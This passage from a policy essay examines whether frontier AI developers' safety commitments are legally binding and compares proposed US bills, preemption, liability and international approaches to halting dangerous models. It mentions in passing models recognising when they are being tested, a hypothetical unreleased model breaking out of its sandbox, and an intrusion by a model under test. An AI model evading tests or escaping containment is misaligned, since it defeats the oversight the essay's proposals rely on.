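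Anthropic's separate compliance framework makes the legal position less certain. The company treats the framework as its response to the California law and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. On that reading, the Attorney General could enforce the framework but not a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping the two separate lets Anthropic set more ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but readers of the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may overestimate how much of it is legally binding.

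The Attorney General might not accept that reading. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the Responsible Scaling Policy well. But the act requires a large developer to publish "a" framework on ten listed subjects, and Anthropic can say it has done so. A court would have to decide whether a second document with the same purpose is also binding. If it were, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably be binding too, even though the company has a separate document for legal purposes.

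The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in these documents or elsewhere, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Anthropic could drop its 14-day waiting period without breaking SB 53, if the period is not part of its legal framework. But if it used a new model for capability research on the third day and then told the public that it had waited 14 days, the Attorney General would have a strong case.

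### Whether a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under a law that does not mention AI. It must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC has often applied this rule to companies that broke promises to protect customers' privacy.

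Safety promises fit the rule less easily. Altman's offer of "employee-like access" for evaluators was vague, and few people choose a chatbot based on how much access evaluators have. OpenAI could also argue that the promise was honest in September and that its practice is still developing. A statement about present facts would support a much stronger case. If a developer told business customers that it monitored every agent around the clock but left a tenth of them unmonitored, the FTC could compare the claim with the records, and a customer might well have relied on the claim.

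Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of its main ways to recover money for consumers. But the agency can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct, with heavy penalties for violations. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. An order could also turn a vague promise into specific requirements, such as regular outside assessments for 20 years.

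Shareholders may instead complain that a false statement led them to pay too much for their shares. If they sue over an ordinary public statement, they must normally show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, that it was important to investors, and that they lost money because the truth came out. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on general expressions of good intent, such as a commitment to responsible development. The law holds companies to a stricter standard in a prospectus. Investors who bought shares issued under it can sue the company over an important false statement without proving intent, and the legal protection for honest forecasts does not cover a first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's statement about a delay of "more than a month" appeared in a prospectus.

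Securities law protects investors' money, but investors may gain when a company breaks a safety promise. Suppose Anthropic secretly ended its training delay two weeks early and the new model raised its profits. The public would have lost part of the protection it was promised, but shareholders would have no loss to sue over unless the secret came out and the share price fell.

### Enforcement so far

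The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act only since August 2026. It has started by requesting information from companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The Commission can go on to test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and can then require changes or restrict sales.

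In the United States, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation is an early step and may end without a complaint.

No state appears to have announced a penalty under a frontier AI law by early December. New York and Illinois could not have done so, because their laws had not taken effect. California could have, but the absence of an announced penalty there is hard to interpret, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may have filed several without anyone outside the government knowing. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymous and combined form, on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report gives a low number, readers will not be able to tell whether there were few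 serious incidents, whether the definition excluded most of them, or whether companies failed to report.

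## Whether the measures should be made compulsory

No current US law gives officials a general power to stop a company from training or releasing a model because it is dangerous. Several proposals from 2026 would create one. They differ mainly in who would hold the power and how close a catastrophe would have to be before they could use it.

### Who could block what

In June Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to "block or deter" deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Fines would depend on worldwide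 revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would also have to hire independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company can choose a lenient one.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, because he now wants the government to be able to stop training as well as releases. His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the 60-to-90-day waiting period) and pacing. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a model or used it internally, and meet safety thresholds before they advanced further. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes an authority to halt the development of any model too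 powerful to contain easily. Amodei calls this an early outline, and a bill would still have to define when a model is too hard to contain.

In October, between these two proposals, Anthropic privately showed lawmakers a much narrower draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of catastrophe through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The catastrophe would have to be on the scale that California's SB 53 covers, which is over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The draft's list of dangers does not include automated research, one of the four in the June framework.

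OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework appears to give the government no veto over model releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan, apparently this one, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. In September OpenAI called for mandatory rules, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted regulation and independent tests before release. A mandatory test is much weaker than a power to block release, because a developer can do badly on the test and still sell the model.

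The most detailed bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. The largest developers would also have to retain a licensed private verifier, which would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the secretary.

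Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say that models already on sale meet this definition. The bill as introduced has a narrower definition, which requires a system to exceed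 human cognitive ability or to be capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A court would still have to decide whether a system that is excellent at mathematics but poor at running a shop exceeds human ability.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block certain releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But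 Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests. The bill would therefore not have covered the intrusion, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June | The government | Deployment | Significant risk of catastrophe, in light of an outside assessment |
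| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Amodei's principles, November | The government | Training or release | When a model is unsafe or too hard to contain; details open |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Apparently nobody | Nothing, though a test may delay release | Not applicable |
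| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | Development, deployment or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | The government | Release | When officials judge a model unsafe; details open |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Operation of systems offered to others | After a reportable incident outside a test |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The new department | Superintelligence at any stage; deployment of other advanced systems | From the start, until the department approves deployment |

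The proposals differ most over near misses. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model that staff use for research has twice broken out of its sandbox without doing much damage. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's October draft, the government would have to argue that a catastrophe was imminent, and two minor escapes would hardly prove that. The Kill Switch Act would not apply, because no customer has access to the model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company might not have been allowed to develop the model yet. Amodei's November principles could cover the case if Congress let an agency act on poor containment alone. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

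### The argument for a law

Safety depends on every frontier developer, including the least careful. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." If six companies each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a voluntary promise for a year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). If legal penalties raised each company's figure to 99 per cent, the chance of a breach would fall to about 6 per cent.

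An American law would not bind a developer in China, and it could do little about open weights that people have already downloaded. If Amodei is right that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a national law would cover the most dangerous models for about that long. Protecting people for longer would require an agreement with China or a way to keep Chinese developers further behind.

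A law would also keep a company from losing ground to rivals because it was careful. But Amodei has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If caution helps a company recruit, the market already rewards it to some extent.

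But this mechanism works best for practices that are visible and require fairly little sacrifice. A well-written risk report may impress an engineer who is choosing between two job offers. A company that keeps its best model out of capability research for 90 days gives up far more, and its rivals gain from the delay. Amodei accepts that competition also drives standards down and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. He does not think anyone should rely on self-regulation alone.

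Legislators also need to know what to test for. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he did not ask for binding rules in 2023 or 2024. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws, showed that the risks had arrived.

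Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, reply that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams quotes them as fearing that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Whether testing should be compulsory depends on the danger. An examiner can test for cyberattack skills by asking a model to break into a practice system and seeing whether it succeeds. Testing for loss of control is harder because the examiner has to predict what the model will do when it no longer thinks it is being tested, and models are getting better at recognising tests. A compulsory cyberattack test is therefore practical now, but passing a test for loss of control would be much weaker evidence of safety.

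When tests of a model are inconclusive, whether it can be used depends on who has the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to justify a suspension, so the model stays in use, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill keeps it off the market until the developer obtains approval.

Finally, the tests need someone competent to apply them. Amodei's example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that CAISI could do the same for AI without enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules.

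Licensed private verifiers could supply some of the missing expertise. Fathom argues that they could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. But a verifier that depends on the companies for business has a reason to be lenient. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators to companies would reduce this danger, because evaluators could not win more clients by being lenient.

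An agency could also misuse its power. The Pentagon banned Anthropic in February, and in June the government's export controls led the company to suspend two models over a jailbreak that unlocked little beyond what weaker models could already do. A president who disliked a particular company could easily use an emergency shutdown power against it. The FRONTIER Act would limit this risk by making orders expire and letting courts review them. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe only under the Act, although they could still claim to be acting for another reason.

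### Regulatory capture, startups and self-policing

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out new competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many businesses making small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.04 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion.

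The proposed thresholds address much of this objection. A startup that earns $20 million and spends $50 million on research would fall outside Anthropic's June framework. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Businesses that adapt other companies' models have more reason to worry. The act counts a model's original training and any later "substantial modification" towards its threshold, and leaves the regulator to define that phrase. Under a broad definition, a bank that retrains a large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer and have to publish its own reports.

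Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download them and remove their safeguards. They may be right, in which case a law that exempts small developers would fail to cover some dangerous models. But including those developers would create the costs that Sacks describes.

Trump prefers to let the companies police themselves. He regards AI as essential to competition with other countries and to the stock market, and has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he replied to the industry's calls for regulation on 14 September by asking when business leaders had ever requested rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Self-policing has the advantage of speed, since six companies signed the Accord 17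 days after Amodei's first essay. But a binding rule would matter most when a company finds the Accord expensive, because the company could otherwise ignore it without breaking the law.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

Trump's question has some plausible answers. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public goodwill and favourable terms for their own safety rules as they prepared to sell shares. Anthropic went public in November in the largest initial offering in history. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as the use of AI in war.

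Regulation could also help the companies against their competitors. A compulsory waiting period would stop rivals from using Anthropic's delays to overtake it, and export controls would hold back Chinese developers. One set of federal rules would be cheaper to follow than several sets of state rules. A government-approved test might reassure hesitant customers.

The same rules could cost them a great deal. A regulator could block a model on which a company had spent billions, and Anthropic's June framework links fines to its own worldwide revenue. Amodei also opposes broad limits on state laws and any protection from lawsuits in return for compliance, though both would benefit his company. These positions are hard to explain as pure self-interest, but a company risks little by taking a position in an essay.

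Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it will accept, and its record is mixed. It supported the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June it wrote that Congress should not displace state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while giving the government only a narrow power to stop a model. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals in its June framework.

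Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, at first called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill at all. He thought it gave auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act but was much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Zvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Bullock also suggested a defence, that a company might limit those powers if it did not trust the president to use them responsibly. This could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide, but not why the draft overrode state laws. Zvi objected to Anthropic promoting such a bill in the last weeks of a Republican Congress, when weak federal rules had their best chance of displacing stronger state ones.

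By 30 November Bullock had become more critical. He welcomed Amodei's essay but said that the only federal safety bill Anthropic had backed was not designed to do what the essay describes. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and proposed a fair test, in which someone would draft the bill the essay describes and ask whether Anthropic supports it.

Other critics think even the November principles are too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, says they would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The 90-day waiting period supports his view, since it would still permit about four generations of models a year. Sanders and Casar want to stop the most advanced development until there are rules. Irreplaceable, a campaign group that models itself on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, wants to halt all frontier development. According to VandeHei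 and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason applies only to a pause that excludes those states. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. His answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

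### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. States may demand more than the federal law does if it is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York would lose its 72-hour deadline under a ceiling but keep it under a floor, and a company could then meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

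In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, with no federal safety rules to replace it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Later proposals have offered something in exchange for preempting state laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would set safety rules and preempt state laws on model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Trahan's office said the preemption would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

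The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as its targets. States could still regulate how people use AI. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, supported the bill because it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards. That argument would be stronger if the three state laws differed enough that a large developer needed more than one framework.

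A federal ceiling on state rules is dangerous when the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. If a new danger appeared in 2028, states would have to wait for Congress to amend the federal law. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and displace only weaker ones. Lieu also says he would reject a ceiling, and Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. Zvi would allow preemption only on the specific matters that a federal law already covers.

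However, preemption is one of the few things that supporters of a federal law can offer its opponents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes and that she might continue without him. A federal floor would make a better law, but the bill might lose its Republican co-author.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

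Some opponents of regulation think that ordinary liability is enough. Under tort law, people harmed by a company can sue it for compensation, usually by showing that it failed to take reasonable care. The prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful without a regulator deciding in advance which tests it should run. The company's engineers, who know the most about the model, can choose the safeguards.

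Liability works poorly for a catastrophe because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion trains a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $5 billion to remove the risk, even though the rest of the world would benefit. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Zvi agrees that the incentives from liability alone do not match the danger.

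If Congress does pass rules, companies may ask that compliance protect them from lawsuits. With this protection, developers would know when they had done enough and would have a strong reason to follow the rules, but they might do nothing more. For example, a company might release a model that passes every compulsory test even though its engineers have found a flaw that no test covers. Full protection would deny a claim to anyone the model harmed, so a court could not consider whether a reasonable company would have waited.

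Amodei opposes a liability shield and would assign responsibility according to fault. California's SB 813 takes a middle course by letting a court consider an outside verification without treating it as conclusive. The bill's approach seems better suited to rules that may soon be out of date, because a developer gets some credit for complying but still has a reason to act on what it knows.

### Agreements between countries

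Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September, as part of a campaign in which both called for regulation and independent testing. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto. It could impose a limit on AI only if those two countries, which have the leading developers, had already agreed on one.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed it on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments. Almost any government could accept that principle, including one that uses AI to control its own people. To restrain a developer, the pact would also have to define control and let outsiders check for it.

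The United States and China have so far taken a smaller step. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But it does not require either country to train its models more carefully, and neither can report an incident that its developers have not noticed.

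Amodei wants to negotiate with China, provided that the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips. These controls protect the lead that he thinks American companies need in order to slow down. He and OpenAI both support three bills that would require closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version of the chip ban would be permanent and also cover remote access, which matters because Chinese developers can rent computing power in other countries.

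Current controls are looser than Amodei's argument requires. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls would improve America's position in any later treaty talks. Stronger controls could also convince Beijing that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, making a treaty harder to reach. Congress could reduce that danger by stating what China would have to do, and let others verify, for the controls to be relaxed.

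### What governments had adopted by December 2026

By 4 December Congress had passed none of these proposals. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final bill should contain or whether it should displace state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported in September that the senators' negotiations were at a standstill. The FRONTIER Act had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan had not yet published the text of her revised version. At the federal level, the companies' main commitments still came from the Accord and the June executive order on testing, both voluntary.

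The November elections changed the prospects for a law making the measures compulsory. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that can block most bills. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if all the Democrats agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

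Public opinion may help, since 64 per cent of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin thinks a strong AI law is unlikely to survive a veto at present. He thinks measures with bipartisan support could pass sooner, including better protection of model weights and perhaps compulsory incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches.

Chip controls may come first. Lawmakers were trying to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress must pass before the end of the year. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support the addition. Lieu also wants Congress to pass his Kill Switch Act before the new members take their seats, but in late November it was still in committee.
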